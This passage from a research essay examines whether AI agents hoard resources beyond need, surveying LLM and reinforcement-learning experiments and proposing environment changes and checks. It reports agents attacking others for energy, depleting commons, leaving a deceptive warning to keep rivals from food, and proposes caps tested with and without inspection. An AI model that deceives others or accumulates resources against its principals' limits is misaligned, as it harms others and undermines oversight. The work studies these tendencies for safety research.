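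The last task sets no amount that the model needs. The model divides up to ten units per step between two goods, and each additional unit of a good adds less reward the more of it the model already has. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first good and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. If the returns were logarithmic, one more unit of the second good would then have added about seven times as much reward as one more of the first. The model was right to collect the maximum each step, but it chose the wrong good. Failures became rarer when the prompt included a sentence explaining that balance increases reward, but GPT-4o mini still finished one such run with 125 units of one good and 1,105 of the other.

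Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate failures and don't report how often each kind occurred. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a summary of the same work that they wrote with Datta Gupta, adds that some runs went well to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Still, the runs bear on Thorstad's point that GPT-4o could explain why collecting useless keys is a mistake. The smaller GPT-4o mini also played sensibly at first, and a test of 30 steps would have missed the worst failures.

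### Spare energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models into a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple creatures that forage for sugar. On a grid of 30 by 30 cells, an agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 when it steps onto an energy source. It can share energy, kill other agents to take theirs, or use 150 units to produce offspring.

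The prompt sets no goal, but it states that an agent dies if its energy drops below zero, and it includes an instruction to describe its "thoughts and feelings". Each agent also sees its age and a list of its descendants. These details suggest a living creature, and a model could easily infer from them that it should try to survive.

In a single-agent test, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. The rest had no use within the run, because the researchers introduced reproduction only in the next experiment. However, the prompt didn't include the length of the run, and a move that reached a source used 2 units and brought in 50. Collecting extra energy took little effort, as collecting spare keys did for the agent that had them along its path.

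Masumori and Ikegami tested reproduction only with GPT-4o mini. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units, but a substantial minority first built up much larger reserves. Some reserve makes sense, because an agent that reproduces with exactly 150 units has nothing left. The prompt gave agents no reason to reproduce early, so there is no best amount to compare the larger reserves with.

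In a later experiment with a cap of 60 agents, GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped moving around once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Agents absorb any energy source they step on, so the GPT-4o agents would have kept collecting energy even if they were not seeking it. An agent's stated plans can also be misleading. In the published sample of one agent's output, the agent had 343 units of energy and ten energy sources nearby. It wrote that it was prioritising "systematic energy accumulation", then chose to stay where it was.

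When two agents had 20 units of energy each and no energy sources, their behavior varied widely by model. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and both Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The attacks are not evidence of over-accumulation, because an agent with 20 units and no energy source needs every unit it can get.

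Adding one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition. With so few trials, a drop from five attacks to one could be due to chance. If the drop is real, GPT-4o's readiness to take energy depended on how it interpreted the situation.

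*The Energy Society* (2026) makes tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, the scarce resource. Each agent has a token budget and stops operating when the budget runs out, so long reasoning about how to save tokens also uses them up. This setup lets researchers measure something Masumori and Ikegami could not, which is whether an agent writes less as its budget shrinks, as it should if it values its reserve.

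### One fish too many

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a commons for language-model agents. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, for at most twelve months, every agent privately chooses how many tons to catch. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons, but it collapses if it falls below 5. The prompt tells agents to maximise their harvest over the long run, so they are instructed to accumulate.

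Five agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake of 100 tons, and the 50 tons left will refill it by the next month. Each agent then catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 11 tons instead, the stock at the start of the month falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth catch empties the lake. Each agent ends up with 39 tons.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), Piatti and colleagues found that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, mostly because the others could not reason about the long-term effects of their catch. An agent that wanted as many fish as possible, and expected its neighbours to reason the same way, would have limited its catch. Depleting the lake is therefore poor evidence of a drive to accumulate.

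For comparison, reinforcement learners with a shared team reward in *Kant-Q* (2026) kept the same lake alive for all twelve months and caught 113 tons each on average. But the catches were unequal, and in 16% of cases an agent took more than its sustainable share for the month. GovSim counts this as over-use even when the others take less and the lake stays full, so a moderate over-use score wouldn't mean that language-model agents were heading for collapse.

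GovSim's standard measures, which *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses, are survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. None of them compares a catch with what the agent needs, because the agents need nothing. More fish is always better. Newer versions change this or vary the agents' motives:

- *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds survival needs and lets five agents write harvest rules as short programs and vote on them. In the harshest setting, the lake can't support all five. Agents readily drafted rules that would remove members to save the rest, but almost never passed them.
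- *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) uses prompts that make agents altruistic or selfish. Smaller models often survived longer as selfish agents, because altruistic ones sometimes harvested too little and starved. Here the prompt sets the motive directly, so a large catch by a selfish agent is no discovery.
- *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares agents' energy use with the best plan for the group and with a calculation of what users would do if each looked after itself. The second comparison helps to separate mistakes from selfishness, since an agent that takes more than even a selfish user would is hurting itself.

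### Orchards with hidden rules

In late 2026, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues) tested eight much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and several open models, in new versions of Melting Pot's Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In the new Commons Harvest, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness before they rot. Hidden rules set the reward for eating an apple at each stage and how quickly fruit regrows afterwards, with about 60 million possible combinations. The stage with the highest reward may not be the one that allows the fastest regrowth.

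Five copies of one model play together and cannot communicate. The rules and map stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, and each agent carries its own notes from one trial to the next. Guo and colleagues repeated this with three different sets of rules per model.

Every team eventually ate all the apples in the orchard. All eight models did better than a scripted player that eats whatever it can as soon as it can, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did so clearly. The strongest model wrote about the conflict between private and shared interests in its notes, but its team still used up the apples. In a team of five different models, one cooperative agent couldn't prevent depletion either, though in the river world one agent could keep the apples growing to its own disadvantage.

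Agents can't store these apples, so the result is about overharvesting rather than stockpiling, as it was for Perolat and colleagues' learners. Each trial starts with a fresh orchard, so an agent that knows a trial is about to end has no reason to spare the last tree. A bare orchard at step 390 may therefore reflect good play, unlike one at step 100. Comparing the time of collapse with the step limit would distinguish the two cases.

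*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trains small language models on Commons Harvest and Cleanup, so its results mix the two kinds of evidence. If such a model overharvested, the habit could come from its training text or from the game. To know which, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it trained on the game.

### Do the models know the game?

Language models are trained on text about overfished lakes, shared pastures and probably Melting Pot itself. An agent that restrains itself may therefore be repeating a lesson from that text, and one that attacks may be imitating fictional characters. In either case, its behaviour would not show how it treats resources in an unfamiliar situation.

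One check is to change the names while keeping the arithmetic, as GovSim does with its three stories about a lake of fish, a pasture and a river that factories share. If the same model harvests differently in each, the story is affecting its choices. Similar harvests would be weaker evidence that the story doesn't matter, because all three are well-known examples of an overused commons and a model may recognise them all. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for killing and found similar behaviour, but GPT-4o seemed to respond strongly to the word "game".

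Altering the rules is a stronger check, because a model that relies on memory then gets the wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 could not have learned from its training text which colour of apple to leave alone in Guo and colleagues' orchard. The general advice to spare some apples still applied, but knowing it did not save any team.

GovSim would allow a sharper test. If the remaining fish grew by half each month instead of doubling, five agents could take only about 6 tons each from a full lake and still let it refill. Agents that took the usual 10 tons from memory would empty it in the third month, while agents that worked from the new rule would not. A model that took 10 tons under both rules would be relying on memory, and its restraint in the original game would be weak evidence of how it would treat a resource not described in its training data.

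## Changes that would make these platforms test acquisition

None of the three platforms has a good whose surplus would be clear evidence that agents hold it for its option value. The AI Economist's agents get utility from the coin they hold, Neural MMO's agents see their task on the first tick, and in many Melting Pot worlds agents have nothing to carry. A researcher could fix most of these problems by editing a reward function or a few rules.

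### An order that comes late

One change would start from a version of Gather-Trade-Build with four goods, such as the one Dizaji has built with wood, stone, iron and soil. Utility would no longer depend on coin. At some point in the episode, each agent would receive an order for three units of one good, with all four goods equally likely. Filling the order would add 20 to the agent's utility, and leftover goods would be worth nothing. Under the labour settings that Zheng and colleagues use, collecting a unit lowers utility by 0.42, with 0.21 for a step to reach it and 0.21 for gathering it.

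An agent that sees its order at the start gathers three units and nets 20 − 1.26 = 18.74. Gathering a fourth would lower that by 0.42.

The order could instead arrive after gathering has ended. The agent would then have to choose its stock before knowing what the order will require, and each complete set of three would give it another one-in-four chance of filling the order.

| Units gathered | Chance of filling the order | Expected net utility |
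|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of one good | 25% | 3.74 |
| 3 each of two goods | 50% | 7.48 |
| 3 each of three goods | 75% | 11.22 |
| 3 each of all four | 100% | 14.96 |

The best plan is to gather all twelve units, and gathering a thirteenth again loses 0.42. An agent that plays perfectly therefore ends every episode with nine useless units, while the informed agent ends with none, and this difference is due entirely to the timing of the order.

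The comparison reverses when the labour cost of gathering is high. A set of three raises the uninformed agent's expected reward by 5, so that agent should gather only if a unit costs less than about 1.67. The informed agent should gather its three units at any cost below about 6.67. At a cost of 3 per unit, the informed agent gathers three and nets 11, while the uninformed agent should gather nothing. An agent that grabs whatever it can would gather a lot in every case, so running the experiment at two labour costs would distinguish it from an agent that is hedging against uncertainty.

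If the market stays open after the order arrives and every good sells for 2 coins, six coins buy the goods for any order. An agent can gather any three units, sell them, then buy the three it needs. The six market orders add 0.30 in labour, so it nets 18.44, almost as much as the informed agent. Before the order arrives, it should hold six coins and no goods, and a seventh coin is worth nothing. Preferring coins to goods is closer to the safety worry than stockpiling a lot of wood, because coins are useful for whichever goal turns up.

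The theory also supports testing many goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking argument from optimal agents to any decision rule that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, such as the goal. Under most parameter settings, such a rule leads to the larger set of outcomes. Here the parameter is the order. With a set of wood, the agent can fill only one order, but with six coins it can fill any of the four. The tendency holds across settings, so an experiment with a single fixed order could not show it.

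The order must come within about 690 steps of gathering at γ = 0.998, or about 137 steps at γ = 0.99, because discounting makes even a full set not worth its labour after that. A reserve might also help in an emergency that never came up in training, but nobody could say how large it should be, so a test could not show that it was excessive. In worlds small enough to compute, POWERplay, an open-source toolkit from Gladstone AI, could quantify the flexibility of coin, because it estimates the instrumental value of a state using Turner and colleagues' definition of power.

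### Upkeep, theft and something worth saving for

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), extra resources do not lower the best an agent can achieve if they give it new options and it keeps all its existing ones without added penalty. They may not raise it either, and the result does not cover whether a trained agent uses the new options well.

A spare unit that takes no effort to keep can't hurt the agent, so the reward gives the agent no reason to discard it, and an observer learns little from finding it in the inventory. Upkeep would give the agent a reason. If each stored unit reduces utility by 0.01 per step, holding a set of three cancels its expected gain of 3.74 in about 125 steps. More usefully, once the order has arrived, the nine surplus units reduce utility by 0.09 per step with no benefit, so the agent should discard them at once. The number it still holds ten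 steps later is probably the cleanest measure of over-accumulation in the design. Neural MMO already lets agents destroy items, but Gather-Trade-Build would need a new action for it.

Theft works differently because it makes stocks risky and guarding them valuable. If a thief empties the agent's bag with probability p before the order arrives, a set of three is still worth gathering as long as 5 × (1 − p) is more than 1.26, or p is below about 75%. Agents should therefore keep gathering under quite heavy theft, and might also spend labour on fences. A researcher should add theft and upkeep in separate runs, much as *The Energy Society* starts from a baseline and changes a single rule in each variant.

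Stocks should also be able to buy something that lasts. Suppose a builder earns 10 coins per house and can pay 50 coins to earn 15 per house from then on. Leave aside the cost of materials and count the houses it has to build to pay for an order:

| Price of the order | Houses without the upgrade | Houses with the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 60 coins | 6 | 9 |
| 150 coins | 15 | 15 |
| 300 coins | 30 | 25 |

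The upgrade pays off only if the order costs more than 150 coins. An agent that expects 60-coin orders and buys the upgrade anyway is investing too much, which its modest coin balance would not reveal. Skill may also matter more than coins for the safety question, since it makes every later goal easier and cannot be stolen.

All of this depends on recording what agents hold at each step, separately for each good, along with every pickup, sale, gift and discard. Most of the published experiments lack such a record. With language-model agents, the transcript is a poor substitute. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) notes that agents may describe loans that never change a balance, or elect an officeholder who has no authority, while a short tool call can shut another agent out of production without any economic language. An inventory log, in turn, would not show a false warning, which can keep rivals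 away from food. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated ecology of language-model agents, one agent left a note warning others that food in the south was reported to be sparse, which the study counts as strategic deception.

### The AI Economist

Removing coin from utility requires changing one formula. Taxes should go too, at least at first, because agents may store wood to shift income between years. The late order requires closing the sources, and the software's action masks could do this by stopping agents from stepping onto source cells once the orders are out. These masks set the probability of a forbidden action to zero. Zheng and colleagues already use them to stop agents from walking onto water and to stop the planner from changing tax rates in the middle of a year.

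One order per episode would give an agent very little to learn from. Sending one in each of the ten tax years, say at step 60 of the year's 100, would be better. A source cell yields about one unit per year on average, so for each of four agents to collect a full set every year, there would need to be around 48 source cells, twelve for each good.

If leftovers spoil at the end of the year, the agent should gather twelve units every year and net 14.96 each time. If they keep, it should maintain a stock of twelve by gathering twelve in the first year and afterwards replacing only the three it has used. From the second year on it then nets 18.74, as much as an agent that knew every order in advance. An agent that still adds twelve each year is over-accumulating. The two versions are a good pair to run because they differ in only one rule, but the best amount to gather differs greatly.

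The skill upgrade is the easiest to add, because Dizaji's variant already lets novices buy building skill from experts. A test of acquisition would be simpler if the environment sold upgrades at a fixed price instead. Otherwise an agent's skill would depend on whether some expert had learned to sell.

### Neural MMO

Neural MMO could test acquisition if the task input were left blank at the start of an episode and filled in later. The task system allows this, since Suárez and colleagues built it so that a predicate can read any part of the game state. The engine records events such as harvests and successful hits, which would supply most of the logging.

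If the task is revealed late in the episode, most agents may already be dead, but if agents have too long to finish it, they can hunt for whatever they need and have no reason to save. A reveal around tick 200, with about 20 ticks to finish, would leave time to buy an item on the global market but rarely enough to win one from an NPC. Each task should call for a different item, such as a hat, a bow or an axe. If every item costs 5 gold, 5 gold covers any task, and gold beyond that is useful only for emergencies.

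However, someone has to sell the items, and a scripted seller that always lists each one at 5 gold would be enough. Johanson and colleagues used a fixed-price marketplace for this in Fruit Market. Researchers would also have to remove the training bonuses for gaining gold and decide what happens to a dead agent's gold.

Varying the bag size would help separate hoarding from the effect of the 12-slot limit. If four spare items are enough to cover every possible task, an agent that carries four whether it has 12 slots or 24 is packing for the tasks, while one that fills both bags is taking whatever fits. With only six slots, an archer in full armour with a bow and arrows has one slot left, so a good player should switch to carrying gold. To keep the agents comparable, a researcher could train them all with 24 slots and block some in each episode, so they get used to bags of every size.

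### Melting Pot

Melting Pot's Fruit Market already lets players carry unlimited fruit, so the natural change is to reveal their tastes late. A player could learn only halfway through the episode, after the trees are bare, whether it gets a reward of 8 for an apple and 1 for a banana or the reverse. Players would have to pick fruit before knowing which kind was worth more to them.

That alone would not produce a surplus, because players can eat everything they carry. Ten apples are worth 80 or 10 depending on the player's taste, as are ten bananas, and any mix of ten averages 45. The edit also has to limit how much a player can eat. If a player can eat only ten pieces after the reveal, carrying ten apples earns 45 on average, while carrying ten apples and ten bananas always earns 80, so the second crop adds 35 to the expected reward. The player then leaves ten pieces uneaten whatever its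 taste turns out to be. Trading would also have to stop at the reveal, or a player could swap the wrong fruit for the right one, as the agent with six coins does.

Territory needs a ceiling on reward. If the reward stopped rising after ten walls, the eleventh would be surplus. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* went further and rewarded only the first claim of a wall in the two-player version. A ceiling would make one existing scenario much more informative. In Territory: Inside Out, a single tested agent can meet four bots that hold moderate territories and mostly tolerate their neighbours. Agapiou and colleagues remark that the agent can do well by claiming a large territory for itself, which is the correct strategy under the current reward. With the ceiling, taking an eleventh wall from a tolerant neighbour would gain the agent nothing and reduce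 the neighbour's reward.

Two existing scenarios in Melting Pot's Factory of the Commons have the same map and rules. In one, the other two players use only the machine that returns a cube, so the visitor needs to keep just one cube for itself. In the other, they use only the machine that doesn't return a cube. The cubes soon run out, and Agapiou and colleagues advise the visitor to protect its own supply out of the others' sight. A researcher could test the same agent in both scenarios without changing any code and see whether it guards its cubes more when guarding them is more useful.

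Hidden Agenda could be changed to test whether agents keep collecting after they have met a shared need. Four crewmates carry gems, at most two at a time, to a deposit, and win when it holds 32. If the hostile fifth player were removed and the game continued after the 32nd gem, further gems would be useless, and researchers could easily count how many the crew still collected.

In Chemistry, agents earn a reward for holding one of the distractor molecules. Agapiou and colleagues report that agents find this strategy very easily and often struggle to discover anything better afterwards. An acquisition test that rewards holding could fail in the same way, with agents that never learn to use what they have stockpiled.

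### Checks

Even a well-designed world can produce misleading results if nobody checks that it works as intended. Several checks have exact predicted results in the late-order economy, and most of them need no new training.

Some test episodes could start with the full set of twelve units already in the agent's bag. An agent that aims for a useful stock should then gather nothing, and one that gathers twelve more is following a routine. Giving the trained agent a free unit just as gathering closes would also measure how much an extra unit is worth to it. A unit that completes the last set should raise its average reward by 5, and one more after that should add nothing. If completing the set doesn't raise the reward, the agent has not learned to use its stock, and the size of that stock means little.

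*Swapped rewards.* An experimenter could show agents the list of possible orders, then remove one good from it. The best stock would fall from twelve units to nine. An agent that still gathered all four goods would be behaving like the "stubborn" decision rule in the retargetability paper, which makes the same choice whatever its parameter.

One change is to add a scripted hoarder, a program that gathers three of each good and fills its order, and compare it with a program that gathers a single set. In theory, they should average 14.96 and 3.74. If the hoarder doesn't win by a wide margin, the map may be too sparse or rivals may take too much, and we could not then infer trained agents' inclinations from their restraint. The Neural MMO competitions lacked this check. A script that spent gold well would have shown whether the agents' idle gold was worthless or they had just failed to use it.

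A matched world would keep the same map, goods and labour but show each order at the start. Agents trained only on orders revealed late should gather three units here if they have learned what the stock is for. If they still gather twelve, they lose 9 × 0.42 = 3.78, a fifth of what they could have had.

Training on a mixture of the two worlds may not remove the habit of always gathering twelve. If 2% of training episodes show the order in advance, the habit lowers the average score per episode by less than 0.08, or about 0.5% of the best possible score. The proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers this situation. Their remedy is to train where the agent falls furthest short, which would immediately pick out the known-order episodes. It assumes the reward on those levels can be trusted, as it can here because the experimenter wrote it.

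The effect in practice is uncertain. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. But a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin gets no reward, while an over-gatherer in the matched world still collects four fifths of the available reward. The pressure to unlearn over-gathering is weaker, so training may need a larger share of known-order episodes.

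Agents pick up some resources just by walking over them, so any count of surplus needs a baseline for accidental pickups. *Goal Misgeneralization* used a random player. Once the monsters were gone, the properly trained agents collected shields at about the random player's rate, so their remaining pickups looked accidental. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would bump into it anyway. The equivalent for the AI Economist would be to count the units that lay directly on the agent's path to somewhere else.

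### Does hoarding only show competence?

An agent that gathers twelve units before a late order is playing well, and its behavior is no more worrying than a shopkeeper stocking four sizes of a shoe. If researchers build a world where accumulation is optimal, finding that agents accumulate shows only that the training worked.

The objection is right about that world taken alone, but the result there is still useful. Radke and colleagues' lone agent never learned to carry water across the map, so learning to save is an achievement, and it is useful to know how capable an agent must be to do it. Evidence of anything more worrying requires moving the same agent to a world where accumulating no longer makes sense, and there are three ways to do this.

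The matched world and the discard test cover the case where the extra resources are useless. Even then, a reinforcement learner that keeps gathering may be failing for lack of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* counts a model as capable of a task if a little further training is enough for it to do the task well. A researcher could therefore briefly train the over-gathering agents on known orders. If they quickly stop over-gathering, they had the skill and were applying it to the wrong goal. If they don't, they may be unable to read the orders at all.

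Language-model agents may still compete for resources when there is plenty. In *TerraLingua*, agents scored higher for aggression and territorial behaviour when food was abundant than under any other condition. The scores, 0.093 and 0.055, are small, and they come from labels on behaviour, so they don't show that agents held more than they needed.

**It leaves others short.** Four agents could share a map with nine units of each of four goods. If three of them each gather a full set of twelve units, the fourth finds nothing and cannot fill its order. Yet the 36 units would be enough to fill all four orders unless every agent drew the same good, which happens in one episode in 64. Once the orders are out, each hoarder has nine units it cannot use. The environment could then offer it a small reward, say 0.5, for giving three to a neighbour who needs them. Refusing leaves both agents worse off,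 so an agent that refuses is attached to the stock itself.

Melting Pot's measures of the background players' reward would show such losses. Leibo and colleagues also describe a test that fills every seat with copies of one agent to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way. In the 36-unit world, four copies of a hoarder would do visibly worse than four copies of an agent that passes on its leftovers. The gridworlds of Pihlakas and Pyykkö score each agent's cooperation separately, adding a point whenever that agent lets the other reach the food. Scoring the four agents this way would show which of them was responsible.

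A reinforcement learner trained only on its own reward has had no reason to spare others, so it would not be surprising if it took all it could before the orders arrived. The test is more informative for agents whose training did include others' welfare, such as the envious and guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues, or for language models. Counting what others lose also tests Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulation at others' expense, which Thorstad distinguishes from their theorem about keeping options open. The conjecture concerns far-sighted agents, so the discount factor γ should be very close to 1 in such a test.

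To test whether agents accumulate when it is forbidden, a researcher could cap each agent's stock at six units and have an inspector check half of the episodes, fining any agent over the limit. Breaking the cap is worth 7.48, the value of the two extra sets. A fine of 10 doesn't deter a calculating agent, because the expected fine is only 5, but a fine of 20 does. An agent that breaks the cap at 10 and respects it at 20 is weighing the fine against the gain, which is competent but also what people fear from a system with access to real money. An agent that still breaks the cap at 20 is accumulating out of habit, against its own interest. Allelopathic Harvest has a penalty that a researcher could adapt for this test. A player whom others zap twice within 50 steps loses 10 points and sits out for 25 steps.

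Thorstad's bank example suggests a further version that removes the inspector but keeps the cap on acquisition. Reinforcement learners can't learn a rule that never affects their reward, so this test makes sense mainly for language models, whose prompt can state the cap in one sentence. If a model respects the cap when nobody checks, its values limit its acquisition, as Thorstad expects of most people.

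### What has been tried, and what it would cost

Researchers have built several of these pieces separately, often outside the three platforms.

| Edit or check | Status |
|---|---|
| Four goods, and building skill for sale | Dizaji, in separate versions of the AI Economist |
| Marketplace with fixed prices | Johanson and colleagues, in Fruit Market |
| Tasks from predicates | Tried in Neural MMO, with the task visible from the first tick |
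| Reward for the first wall or apple only | Tried in Melting Pot in 2026 |
| Penalties for excess food and drink | Pihlakas and Pyykkö, in their own gridworlds |
| Survival paid for from a shrinking budget | *The Energy Society*, with language models |
| Moving agents to a world where the stock is useless | Langosco and colleagues, with keys and chests |
| Coin removed from utility, orders or tasks revealed late | Proposal |
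| Varied bag size, ceiling on walls, late tastes in Fruit Market | Proposal |
| Extra starting stock, scripted hoarder and storage caps as tests of acquisition | Proposal |

Most of the compute goes to training. Suárez and colleagues report that Neural MMO 2.0 simulates roughly 3,000 agent steps per processor core per second, or about 250 million a day. They measured this with agents that acted at random and could not die, and the figure excludes the time the network needs to learn. At that speed, a training run of a billion steps would take one core nearly four days. A modest design, with early and late tasks, two gathering costs and ten seeds for each combination, needs 40 such runs, or about 154 core-days. At the speeds PufferAI reports for the newer version, the same 40 billion steps would take less than a day.

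The checks take little compute by comparison, so few researchers would have a good reason to leave out the scripted hoarder. A full episode with 128 agents is about 131,000 agent steps, or 44 seconds on one core, so a thousand test episodes take about 12 hours.

Zheng and colleagues trained for a billion steps on 15 processors, running 30 copies of the economy at once. Ponse and colleagues' EconoJax would be much faster, but someone would have to add the extra goods and orders. In Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues trained every agent for a billion steps, so one run of a sixteen-player world took sixteen billion steps of experience, and they did three runs per world.

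Whether agents can learn the task may matter more than processor time. The labour penalty has to start low, as it did for Zheng and colleagues, and the known-order agents need the same schedule for the comparison to be fair. Removing helpful bonuses could also keep agents from learning. Agapiou and colleagues trained agents on Melting Pot's cooking games without the bonus that earlier researchers had used, and they attribute the very low scores to how hard the games are to explore without it. Researchers could keep such a bonus early in training if it rewards filling an order and never rewards holding goods, and remove it well before the test.

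The AI Economist is the best place to begin because it has few agents, a short list of actions and an order whose value a researcher can calculate by hand. In Neural MMO, an agent would have to stay alive, earn gold, find a seller and keep some of the gold before it could learn anything from a late task. If Neural MMO agents failed to save, the result would mean little unless a scripted agent that saves had done better in the same world.
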